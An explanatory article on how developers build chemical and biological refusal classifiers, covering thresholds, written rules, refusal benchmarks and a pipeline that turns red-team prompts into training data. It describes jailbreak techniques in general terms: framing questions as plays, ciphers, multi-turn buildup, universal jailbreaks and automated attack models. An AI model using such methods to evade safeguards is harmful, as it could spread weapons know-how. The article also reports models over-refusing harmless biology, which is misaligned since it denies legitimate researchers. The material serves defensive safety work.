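# Training refusal classifiers for chemical and biological misuse: red-team data, adversarial training and distillation

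## What is a refusal classifier, and why do chemistry and biology get their own?

A refusal classifier is a model that scores a request to an AI system, the system's answer, or both together, and triggers a refusal or a substitute for one when the score passes a set threshold. It is usually far smaller than the model it monitors. Developers run these classifiers alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, to block help with weapons that the main model would otherwise give. Since 2025, both companies have used classifiers that they built specifically for chemical and biological weapons.

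These classifiers learn from labelled examples, much as spam filters do. The developer collects a large set of exchanges, labels each one harmful or harmless, and adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as often as possible. Most of the difficulty is in getting the right examples and handling text that resembles none of them.

### One exchange through a guarded system

Suppose a student asks a guarded chatbot how chemists make aspirin, a standard exercise in a first college course. Before the main model writes anything, an input classifier gives the request a score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that the request is forbidden. The developer chooses a threshold above which the system acts. If the threshold is 0.5, an aspirin question that scores 0.01 goes to the main model.

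The main model then starts its answer, producing one token (a fragment of text about the size of a short word) at a time. An output classifier can therefore score the answer as the model writes it, and the system can stop the answer partway through. The system doesn't interrupt the answer to the aspirin question, and the student has no reason to know that anything checked the exchange.

If the student had asked for a chemical weapon, the input score should have passed the threshold, and the main model would not have started its answer. The output check is there for harmful requests that are hard to recognize from their wording. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this pairing of an input and an output classifier. A written list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution, defines what the classifiers should allow and block. In the paper's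 example, a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is not.

Products handle a high score differently. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes monitors, the company's word for its classifiers, that block the answer and start an automated review, with human reviewers where needed. The company may then suspend the account. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, the system instead passes the flagged request to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Opus 5 has enough knowledge to be useful but cannot help a malicious user as much. A student whose homework sets off the classifier by mistake therefore gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of no answer.

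If a user's request sets up a private code, an answer written in that code can look innocent to a classifier that doesn't see the request. The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* therefore replaced separate request and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request.

It also added a first stage that takes little compute. While a language model writes, it computes large arrays of internal numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe is a very small classifier that turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a score, so running it takes almost no extra compute. In Anthropic's design, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier and makes the final judgement. The first stage can be set to flag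 exchanges readily because it only escalates them and never refuses. The extra compute fell from 23.7% with the first system to roughly 1%, which matters a good deal because the check has to run on every conversation.

### The threshold and its two errors

Write *s* for the score of an exchange and *t* for the threshold. The system acts when *s* ≥ *t*, and two numbers describe how well it does so:

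- The true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges with *s* ≥ *t*.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges with *s* ≥ *t*.

A false positive is a harmless exchange that the classifier flags, such as a patient asking what a blood test result means, and a false negative is a harmful exchange that scores below the threshold. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) reports that its monitor missed four of 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe, a true-positive rate of 98.7%.

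Lowering the threshold *t* catches more harmful exchanges but also stops more harmless ones, and only a better classifier can improve one rate without worsening the other. Because almost everybody who asks about chemistry or biology means no harm, most alarms are false even when the false-positive rate is tiny. Suppose ten exchanges in a million are harmful, and the classifier has a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It will stop about ten harmful exchanges and about a thousand harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms will be false. These numbers are illustrative, but any plausible ones would also make most alarms false, which is why developers care about fractions of a percent that would seem negligible in another setting.

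### Red teams and jailbreaks

Developers pay people to attack a classifier to find out where it fails. As a harmless example, suppose a restaurant chain's chatbot must never reveal the recipes for the chain's ten house sauces. A tester asks it to write a play in which a cook recites the mustard recipe. This request is a red-team prompt, which a person or a model writes to test whether it can get forbidden output past the safeguards. If the chatbot includes the recipe in the play, the tester has found a jailbreak. The jailbreak is universal if the same request works for all ten recipes with only the name of the sauce changed.

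AI laboratories train "helpful-only" models to comply even when the answer is unsafe. They use these models in internal testing to see what the main model could do if it didn't refuse. In one test, OpenAI's helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini could put together information on every stage of making a biological threat, while the versions meant for release consistently refused the operational planning questions.

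Helpful-only models are also useful for grading harmful material, because a model with ordinary refusal training may refuse to grade it. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public contest in which visitors tried to jailbreak a guarded Claude model, and a second Claude model graded whether the answers they extracted contained enough harmful detail to count. The grader declined to grade about 1% of the submissions.

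### What a refusal classifier is not

Refusal training, the older defence, teaches the main model to decline dangerous requests, so the tendency to decline becomes part of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A classifier is separate from the main model. For example, Anthropic's system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology, while Mythos goes to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A company could hardly sell the same model in both forms if the whole defence were in the weights.

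A classifier is also quicker to fix because it is separate from the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and by August 7 it had rewritten the biology classifier's rules, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier.

But a classifier can only let an answer through, stop it or send it elsewhere, whereas a model can be trained to adjust what it writes. OpenAI trains its models to answer dual-use questions (those whose answers serve both legitimate work and weapons) in general terms that an expert can use, without the step-by-step detail a novice would need. Developers therefore use both defences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes training models to decline, classifiers and later analysis of misuse patterns as layers of defence, none of them perfect alone.

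The name can also cause confusion, because researchers sometimes use "refusal classifier" for a tool that labels whether a finished answer was a refusal. Such tools measure a model's answers but don't block them. OpenAI's system card for o3 uses an automatic grader of this general kind, which marks whether an answer broke the company's policy and whether the model complied with a benign request. On the standard test set, o3 complied with 84% of the benign requests. From here on, "refusal classifier" means a model whose score can change what the user receives.

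### Why chemical and biological weapons get their own

The first reason is the size of the possible harm. An abusive message that gets past a general content filter does limited damage, and a moderator can remove it later, but nobody can take back a weapon recipe once a user has it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable elsewhere. The company judged the risk serious enough to launch the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

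It is less clear how reliable these assessments are. The developers made them, and OpenAI concedes that its own depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon and cannot predict real misuse. It also notes that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. The case for dedicated classifiers rests on precaution. OpenAI put its monitor on o3 while it still rated the model below the level at which it expects a model to give novices meaningful help.

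Making a weapon also takes many steps, which helps the defender. OpenAI's tests divide the making of a biological threat into five stages, from the first idea to release, and someone without training would need good answers at each of them. If a trick gets past the safeguards on half of all forbidden questions, independently from one question to the next, the chance that it works on ten in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, a little under one in a thousand. A real attacker would have better odds, since they can retry and can switch tricks between questions, but the calculation still shows why an imperfect safeguard may be worth having. It also shows why Anthropic regards universal jailbreaks as the greatest danger, because with a universal jailbreak the questions are no longer independent, and an attacker who gets the first answer can get the rest. Anthropic designed the bug bounty for its prototype classifiers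 around this idea. It gave outsiders ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to all ten.

Dangerous chemistry and biology also overlap with ordinary science, which makes a general filter unsuitable. A person with no special knowledge can usually recognise a threat or a slur, but telling a dangerous laboratory question from a routine one takes training, and sometimes the text alone isn't enough to tell. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic gives both examples and adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

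The people who write a classifier's rules and check its examples need to know chemistry or biology, but people with that knowledge are rarely good at breaking AI systems. OpenAI found that most expert red-teamers could not judge how harmful an answer about biology was, while most biologists had no experience exploiting a model's weaknesses, so it paired them for the most sophisticated tests.

Biology gets more attention than chemistry, and much of the published reasoning about "chemical and biological" safeguards is really about biology. OpenAI, for example, focuses on measuring biological capability because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it treats the results as representative of the whole category.

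### From content moderation to dedicated classifiers

Classifiers were first used alongside language models for general content moderation. In August 2022 OpenAI offered developers a free moderation service that scored text for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and a year later it described using GPT-4 to label content according to a written policy. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, an openly available model that checks both the user's request and the answer against a list of categories. A later version had more than a dozen categories, one of which was weapons of mass destruction.

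The specialised systems arrived in 2025. In February Anthropic published its constitutional classifiers, with a prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and a week-long public demonstration limited to chemical weapons. In April OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a new monitor for biological and chemical risk. The monitor was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before giving a verdict. By June OpenAI had biology monitors on every product that offered its frontier models. Anthropic later ran its two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month.

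Ordinary users began to notice the classifiers with Fable 5, in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average across all topics, and flagged questions initially went to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, the August revision cut how often biology questions fell back to the weaker model by about 85%, but professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there.

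The current version keeps the arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and biomedical research organisations are invited to apply for Mythos 5.2.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had already chosen to pause the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The pause is separate from the six-week delay in the headlines, which applies to the start of training for the next model (Lotz, 2026,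 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The passage doesn't specify whether the problem is with the classifiers for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

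## Who decides which questions are forbidden, and how is that written down?

Training adjusts a classifier until its scores match its labels, so at best it reproduces the rule behind those labels. Suppose a developer forbids every question about growing viruses. A perfect classifier trained on that rule will block every vaccine maker who asks one, and it will let through any dangerous question the rule doesn't cover. The developer's tests won't reveal either mistake because their labels come from the same rule, so a true-positive rate of 99% means only that the classifier flags 99% of what the rule forbids.

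The companies currently write these rules themselves, usually with outside advice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how it did this for a product that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, some of them from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, to identify the steps an attacker would have to complete and where a model could help. It based its list of content categories on the result. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether a developer's biological safeguards work or how they compare with another developer's.

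Companies differ widely in how often their models refuse requests. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. Each set of three requests kept the task the same and changed only the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one that official lists mark as a toxin or as belonging to a tightly controlled organism. The most permissive model refused 0.1% of the requests and the strictest refused 94.6%. Refusal rates could be predicted from the company that made the model but not from the company's home region, although the sample included only one European model.

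### A written rule for chemical weapons

Anthropic published a complete constitution in its 2025 study of classifiers for chemical weapons. The constitution's short forbidden section covers conversations about acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use. The section also covers ways around the controls on buying and exporting restricted chemicals, including those on Schedule 2, which lists some chemicals with more peaceful uses.

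Tying the rule to the treaty makes it easier to apply, because anyone can check whether a chemical is on Schedule 1, while people can disagree about which chemicals are "dangerous", a word that also covers household bleach. The main prohibition applies only when a listed chemical is combined with a forbidden activity. A history student can therefore ask how armies used mustard gas in the First World War, and the constitution explicitly permits basic or vague information about chemical weapons. The weakness of a fixed list is that a chemical missing from it falls outside the written rule, however harmful it is.

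The permitted part is much longer and has three kinds of category:

- Harmless chemistry, such as common medicines, cooking and school experiments.
- Harmful non-chemistry, such as forging an identity card or running a phishing scam.
- Harmless non-chemistry, such as gardening advice or help with an essay.

Forgery is labelled "harmless" because this classifier only has to detect requests about chemical weapons, and the main model's refusal training handles forgery. If every sinister example in the training data concerned chemical weapons, the classifier could learn to flag anything sinister. The forgery examples force it to learn what is specific to chemical weapons. Some of the harmless non-chemistry categories seem to serve a similar purpose, because they use words from the forbidden list, and a classifier that merely reacted to words like "purify" would get them wrong. Examples are purifying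 natural gas, scaling up production in agriculture, and developing a release system for a computer program.

A classifier can inherit a notion of harm from the model it is built on. Anthropic trained classifiers on the same data from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: one with only its initial training on text, one further trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one trained to help even with harmful requests. The version with only initial training made the best classifier. Anthropic suggests this is probably because refusal training leaves habits that conflict with the written rule. For instance, a model may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

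### How harmless examples help to catch harmful ones

A language model writes training exchanges for each category in the constitution. To test the permitted list's contribution, Anthropic trained classifiers without the exchanges generated from it, keeping only a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including those exchanges improved robustness by more than 40%, where robustness is the share of jailbreak attempts the classifier catches while its false-positive rate stays within a fixed limit.

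The permitted list contains no attacks on chemical-weapons safeguards, but it affects robustness through the threshold. The developer chooses the lowest threshold *t* that keeps the false-positive rate at or below α, the highest rate the developer will accept. Robustness is the true-positive rate at *t*. The harmless exchanges with the highest scores therefore determine how low the threshold can go.

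Suppose α is 1%, so the classifier may flag at most ten of the developer's 1,000 harmless test exchanges. If twenty questions about garden pesticides score 0.8, the threshold has to be above 0.8, and a disguised weapons question that scores 0.6 gets through. Now the developer adds harmless chemistry to the training data, and the pesticide questions drop to 0.2. If no other harmless exchange scores above 0.4, the threshold can be lowered to 0.5. The classifier then catches the disguised question, which still scores 0.6.

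In the chemical-weapons study, Anthropic chose the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within several limits. Under one limit, the guarded system could flag at most half a percentage point more multi-turn conversations than the unguarded model refused, measured on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Anthropic then removed each of the three permitted kinds in turn. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single kind mattered most for both. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic also looked for harmless topics that one version of a classifier blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained. This reduced false positives, which suggests that the list can be improved after the first draft.

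More harmless data doesn't always help, though. Anthropic's automated red teaming also produced supposedly benign examples, but some were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data noisier. The company therefore left this benign data out when training its chemical-weapons classifiers. Examples near the boundary could do the most to show where it is, but if two nearly identical exchanges carry opposite labels, the classifier has no consistent difference to learn.

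### Three levels instead of two

A yes-or-no rule works fairly well for chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. It works less well in biology, where someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon may need the same laboratory method. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent therefore have three levels. Teran compares them to a traffic light in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*.

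The red level covers help with weapons work that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, and OpenAI trains the model to refuse all of it. The yellow level covers any help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this can include work on vaccines and medicines. The model answers these dual-use questions only in general terms. The green level covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

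A classifier that sorts answers into levels is more flexible than a yes-or-no classifier because the AI developer can treat the same level differently for different users. OpenAI planned a trusted access programme in which vetted customers, such as the vaccine developer, would get detailed yellow-level answers while red-level answers stayed blocked.

The line between yellow and green is hard to learn. OpenAI tested its monitor on a deliberately difficult set, which included borderline cases labelled by biologists and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the exchanges that the experts put at yellow or red. Of the exchanges it flagged, 64.7% were flagged correctly, and the experts would have allowed the rest. These figures partly reflect OpenAI's choice to accept more false alarms in order to catch more harmful exchanges.

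### BioTIER

SecureBio has built a graded scheme that any developer can use. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 test prompts, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' consensus. The prompts fall into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a very narrow group of the most dangerous topics. Models should refuse these for practically everyone, and developers should also remove such material from the training data.
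- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern (149 prompts) covers research with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse the general public but answer verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, and models should answer everyone. Ten of its 24 themes are deliberately close to the line, such as general or widely known facts about virology and biological weapons.

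The scheme resembles OpenAI's, but BioTIER tests both whether models refuse forbidden questions and whether they answer permitted ones. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on the first two sets and zero on the third. The researchers gave every prompt to each of 52 models ten times, and a jury of three language models judged whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. Answers that gave general background instead of the requested detail counted as refusals, so OpenAI's way of handling yellow-level questions would pass.

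The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts in the first two sets. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless set. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered the fewest harmless prompts (76.3%), which at first glance suggests that caution makes a model less useful.

Marshall and colleagues argue that a better-drawn line between allowed and forbidden questions would reduce refusals of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the similarly strict Claude Opus 4.7 refused were mostly on themes close to the line, so these models were misjudging borderline questions rather than rejecting biology as a whole. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded". The researchers also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and July 2026. Its refusals of dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%,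 apparently because Google added a filter outside the model, while its score on the harmless set changed by at most about two percentage points.

The Gemini result shows that a fairly permissive system can become much stricter with little trade-off. It doesn't show that a system already refusing 95% of dangerous prompts can do the same, and the trade-off appears at that level. Still, *RefusalBench* offers some evidence that refusing more often doesn't make a model better at telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Weidener and colleagues calculated Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of its predecessors, with no improvement in detecting dual-use requests.

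BioTIER also found that one theme, which the researchers left unnamed for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Because so many companies' models miss the same theme, the most likely explanation is that the companies' rules omit it, although the results can't rule out that the rules cover it and the safeguards fail.

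All these scores depend on where the benchmark draws the line. The *RefusalBench* rules put a request to design a protein that binds a bacterial toxin in the dual-use tier because the toxin is on an official list, though such a protein could be the start of a treatment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives BioTIER results for a newer model, Beam, notes that the benchmark measures refusal under one particular policy for general users. Beam refused 62.9% of the catastrophic prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones, so it was slightly stricter with the set that BioTIER treats as less dangerous.

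The most direct test of the argument would be to change which questions one classifier forbids and see what else changes. Anthropic did something close to this in August 2026, when it rewrote its biology constitution. Far fewer harmless questions went to the weaker model afterward.

### When the experts disagree

A clearer rule helps only if the people applying it reach the same answers. The best available measurement of this comes from computer security, which has a similar dual-use problem. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators rated items on a graded scale. Pairs of annotators chose the same band 52.5% of the time, and the same or a neighbouring band 86.8% of the time. Most disagreements were by a single band, but a classifier needs a cutoff somewhere on the scale, and a one-band disagreement near the cutoff can put the same item on either side of it.

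Krippendorff's α, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the annotators had assigned labels at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The three annotators reached 0.615, a little below the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement among biologists may be higher or lower, but OpenAI acknowledges that experts do not fully agree on dual-use technologies, and Marshall and colleagues concede that their labels involve subjective judgement.

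A vaccine manufacturer and an attacker could ask the same question, word for word, about growing a virus more efficiently. A labeller can ignore who is asking and judge only what the answer would enable, which is how OpenAI's yellow level works. This makes labels consistent because nobody has to guess at motives, but the manufacturer gets the same label as the attacker.

A classifier that judged apparent intent would be less likely to block the manufacturer. The instructions for Anthropic's chemical-weapons input classifier allow some judgment of this kind. They say that an ordinary conversation about a cake recipe could in principle conceal something else, but that the classifier should treat it as harmless unless something looks strange. However, a good cover story is easy to invent, and a classifier that trusts stated purposes will reward people for inventing them. A careless student may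 also sound more alarming than a careful attacker.

The labeller can also abstain. *CyberDualEval* allowed this, and its annotators marked 24 of 1,290 judgements as uncertain, which the analysis treated as missing. Leaving doubtful examples out of the training data avoids unreliable labels, but the classifier still has to score every exchange it receives. Its score for the vaccine question will depend on which labelled examples the question most resembles, and nobody will have decided how to treat it. Anthropic avoided this for text too obscure for anyone to tell what it is about by instructing the classifier to flag it.

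Developers could instead keep the disagreement in the data. If three of ten experts call an exchange harmful and training uses all ten labels, the score that minimises the usual training error is 0.3. The developer can then choose openly what share of experts must object before the classifier blocks an answer. At a threshold of 0.5 the classifier follows the majority, and at 0.2 it blocks anything that more than a fifth of the experts would forbid.

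### How much to forbid

One argument for a broad rule is that if experts can't agree where the danger begins, a developer can place the line well short of it and accept some needless refusals. OpenAI takes this approach, and considers the remaining risk from grey areas small enough because its policy errs on the conservative side. A broad rule is also easier to apply, since people agree much more readily on whether a question is about biology than on whether it is dangerous. A
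classifier for a broad rule is also quicker to build. Anthropic says that waiting for a more refined classifier would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months, so it began with a very broad one.

The case for a narrow rule is that dangerous knowledge is a tiny part of biology, so a broad rule mostly stops people who mean no harm. A narrow rule also lets the developer describe the forbidden topics precisely and fill the training data with harmless examples from related topics, which in Anthropic's experiments made the classifier better at catching attacks. But a narrow rule depends on the developer having thought of every dangerous topic, and the gap BioTIER found suggests that this is difficult.

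A strict rule at one company does little to stop someone who is willing to use another company's model. The most permissive model in the BioTIER tests answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse. Marshall and colleagues conclude that developers need a shared minimum standard. Companies would probably find it easier to agree on a short list of catastrophic topics than on a broad one. Strictness at a single company still has some value while its model is ahead of the rest. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of openly available ones, which make up most of the more permissive models in the tests.

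## How are red-team prompts turned into training data?

Turning a raw red-team prompt into a usable training example takes eight steps. Anthropic has described most of them for its 2025 classifiers, though it withheld some details for security. Suppose a tester disguises a forbidden question, "how do I make substance X?", as a scene in a play. The developer can't simply label the scene harmful and train on it, because the disguise may have changed the question, and a hundred near-copies of the scene could teach the classifier to block plays.

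The core of Anthropic's training data was exchanges that a helpful-only model wrote from the constitution. When the company added automated red-team attacks, these and the harmless examples included to balance them generally made up less than 2% of the dataset.

### 1. Collecting prompts

Domain experts can tell which substances are worth asking about and what a useful answer would contain. OpenAI paired them with professional red-teamers, and also had trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology help write and check its evaluation data.

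Bug bounties attract people who are good at disguising questions. Anthropic received 800 applications for its first one, invited 405 people, and estimates that 183 of them took part actively. They spent roughly 4,700 hours and submitted 113 reports. More than 30 reports contained successful attacks on the easiest of the ten questions, but only four did for the hardest, so a dataset built only from successful attacks would cover some topics much better than others.

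OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July, doubling the top reward to $50,000 and requiring participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for a single prompt that would get a fresh chat to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. Such a prompt would make a good training example, but OpenAI doesn't commit to using submissions that way in either announcement.

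Human red-teamers are slow to find working attacks. In a later round of testing, they sent 695,000 queries to Anthropic's older type of classifier and found 13 attacks that drew substantial answers to more than five of the eight target questions. That is about one attack per 53,000 queries.

In automated red teaming, a model writes the attacks. Anthropic gives a helpful-only model descriptions of known tricks and asks it for new attacks. For a long conversation, the model writes an outline and then fills in each stage. An attack about substance X, for example, might begin with small talk and reach the real question several turns later. Successful attacks go into a pool that supplies examples for the model's next attempt.

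*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models because, it said, human red teaming can't supply enough varied attacks to train on. OpenAI trained it through self-play, rewarding the attacker for causing a failure and a group of defending models for resisting while still finishing their original task. In tests against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios that it hadn't trained on, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios.

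GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a webpage, email or file that the model will read. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, not a refusal classifier. Extending the method to biology would be harder because judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes expertise, whereas a computer can check whether a model uploaded a file it shouldn't have.

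The remaining source is flagged traffic, such as the conversations that OpenAI's monitors send for review. OpenAI credits lessons from deployment with significant improvements to its systems, but it is unclear whether those lessons included new training examples. Real traffic shows what attackers try, but the flagged part contains only what the existing monitor detected. If the monitor missed the play about substance X, the flagged traffic won't include it.

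### 2. Checking that the attack works

A red-team prompt that asks for a play can fail as an attack even if the model writes the play. If no character explains how to make anything dangerous, labeling the scene "harmful" would teach the classifier to flag harmless fiction.

The developer therefore gives a helpful-only model both the plain question and the play, and compares the two answers. If they share enough content, the play still works as a request for how to make substance X. A helpful-only model rarely refuses, so a useless answer probably comes from a flaw in the prompt.

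Anthropic used a scoring rule for this comparison when it built its test set. A helpful-only model answers the plain question five times, and another model condenses the answers into a list of the topics they tend to share. If X were bread, the topics might include kneading, proving time and oven temperature. Let *m* be the average number of listed topics that a plain answer covers. The answer to the disguised prompt must cover at least

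max(2, ⌈*m*/4⌉)

topics, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and a final model must agree that it answers the original question. If plain answers cover ten topics on average, the disguised prompt has to draw out three. For automated attacks Anthropic used a simpler check, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet read both answers and judged whether they overlapped enough.

Anthropic found that it needed to check whether each automated attack produced an answer to the question it started from. The attacks often didn't, and training on these loosely related attacks made the classifiers worse. When Anthropic accepted every attack that produced harmful output, even output that didn't answer the original question, the classifiers blocked too many harmless prompts.

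Human attackers also stray from the original question. Anthropic gave a helpful-only model a random tenth of the prompts from its bounty, and even without safeguards, only about 16% got a sufficiently detailed answer. The company says this is probably because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

The check can be too lenient. Anthropic concluded that the testers with the most successful bounty reports had mainly exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got answers so long that they covered many topics.

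Discarding attacks that the model answers badly can also be too strict, because some ways of disguising a request make the model less competent. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test at 74% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. A later model may answer well an attack that a developer discarded because the current model answered it badly.

### 3. Labelling

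Once the play has passed the check, it gets the same label as the question inside it, "harmful", so nobody has to interpret the play itself.

The label also depends on whether the classifier reads the request or the answer. If the model replies to the play with only a safety warning, the request is labeled harmful but the answer is labeled harmless. Anthropic had its helpful-only model write both harmful and harmless answers to each question, so that the output classifier would learn to judge what an answer contains and not just its subject.

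As an exception, Anthropic's rules count any attempt to teach the model a cipher or private language as harmful, whatever the message contains.

Giving a whole exchange a single label is a problem when the classifier has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. The answer about substance X may open with two sentences that could also begin a chemistry lesson. If that opening appears equally often under both labels in the training data, ordinary training pushes its score towards 0.5, even though those sentences are harmless.

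Anthropic dealt with this in its linear probes by giving some tokens more influence on training than others. Write *zₜ* for the probe's raw score at token *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The error at that token gets the weight

*wₜ* = exp(*zₜ*/τ) / Σₛ exp(*zₛ*/τ),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The tokens that already look most harmful dominate, and the innocent opening counts for almost nothing. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, which is useful because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

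### 4. Removing refusals and off-topic answers

Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or answer a different question. If a model responds to "how do I make substance X?" with an apology, and the dataset labels that apology as harmful, the output classifier learns to treat apologies as harmful. It may then flag the main model for declining to give tax advice. Labeling an off-topic answer about baking bread as harmful would similarly teach the classifier to flag harmless content.

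Anthropic uses a prompted language model to find and remove accidental refusals, a step it lists among easily overlooked details. It says removing both refusals and off-topic answers is crucial, but it published no measurement of how much leaving them in hurts the classifier.

### 5. Adding harmless near-neighbours

If substance X appears only in harmful examples, the classifier can identify them all by flagging the name. The developer therefore adds harmless questions about X, such as what it is, whether international law bans it, and how civilians can protect themselves from it. Anthropic had a model write roughly as many of these conversations as there were automated attacks.

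Anthropic trained the prototype classifiers for its bug bounty partly on automated red-teaming attacks and found that this improved them. But it then left automated red-teaming data out of its chemical-weapons classifiers because the "benign" examples were noisy. A model asked to write a harmless question about substance X can easily write one that an expert would forbid.

These findings are compatible, though neither was published with figures. Anthropic changed much between the two systems, including the constitution, the amount of training data and the number of augmentations. The later system also had an explicit list of permitted topics, which already supplied plenty of harmless chemistry. The prototype favoured robustness over convenience so heavily that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the effect of a few mislabelled harmless examples would have been hard to notice. Such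 examples mattered once Anthropic strictly limited false positives.

So the evidence is stronger against poorly chosen balancing examples than against automated attacks. In its January 2026 study, Anthropic still listed automated red teaming as a future way to improve its training data.

### 6. Augmenting the examples

The developer can turn the play about substance X into many examples by rewording it, translating it into Portuguese, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), adding another kind of jailbreak, or applying several of these changes in a row. With 20 such transformations, one question has 20 versions that use a single transformation and 20 × 19 = 380 that use two different ones, counting each order separately. A thousand questions then give 400,000 examples.

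Anthropic trained classifiers with different numbers of transformations and found that using more transformations generally made the classifiers more robust. Larger training sets also helped.

Harmless examples need the same augmentation. If all the Portuguese text in the dataset is about substance X, the classifier may learn to flag harmless Portuguese text too. Anthropic trained its prototype on augmented versions of both harmful and harmless examples.

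Transformations can also damage the question, particularly when combined, so the check from step 2 is worth repeating. Anthropic did this for the prompts in its automated tests and removed any whose answer no longer overlapped enough with the answer to the plain question.

### 7. Mixing in ordinary traffic

Most chatbot users want help with things like essays, code or dinner. A classifier trained only on examples about substance X and its near-neighbours may classify such requests unpredictably, so the developer adds a large pool of ordinary conversations to the training data. Anthropic collected its pool from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations. Its later study suggests that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

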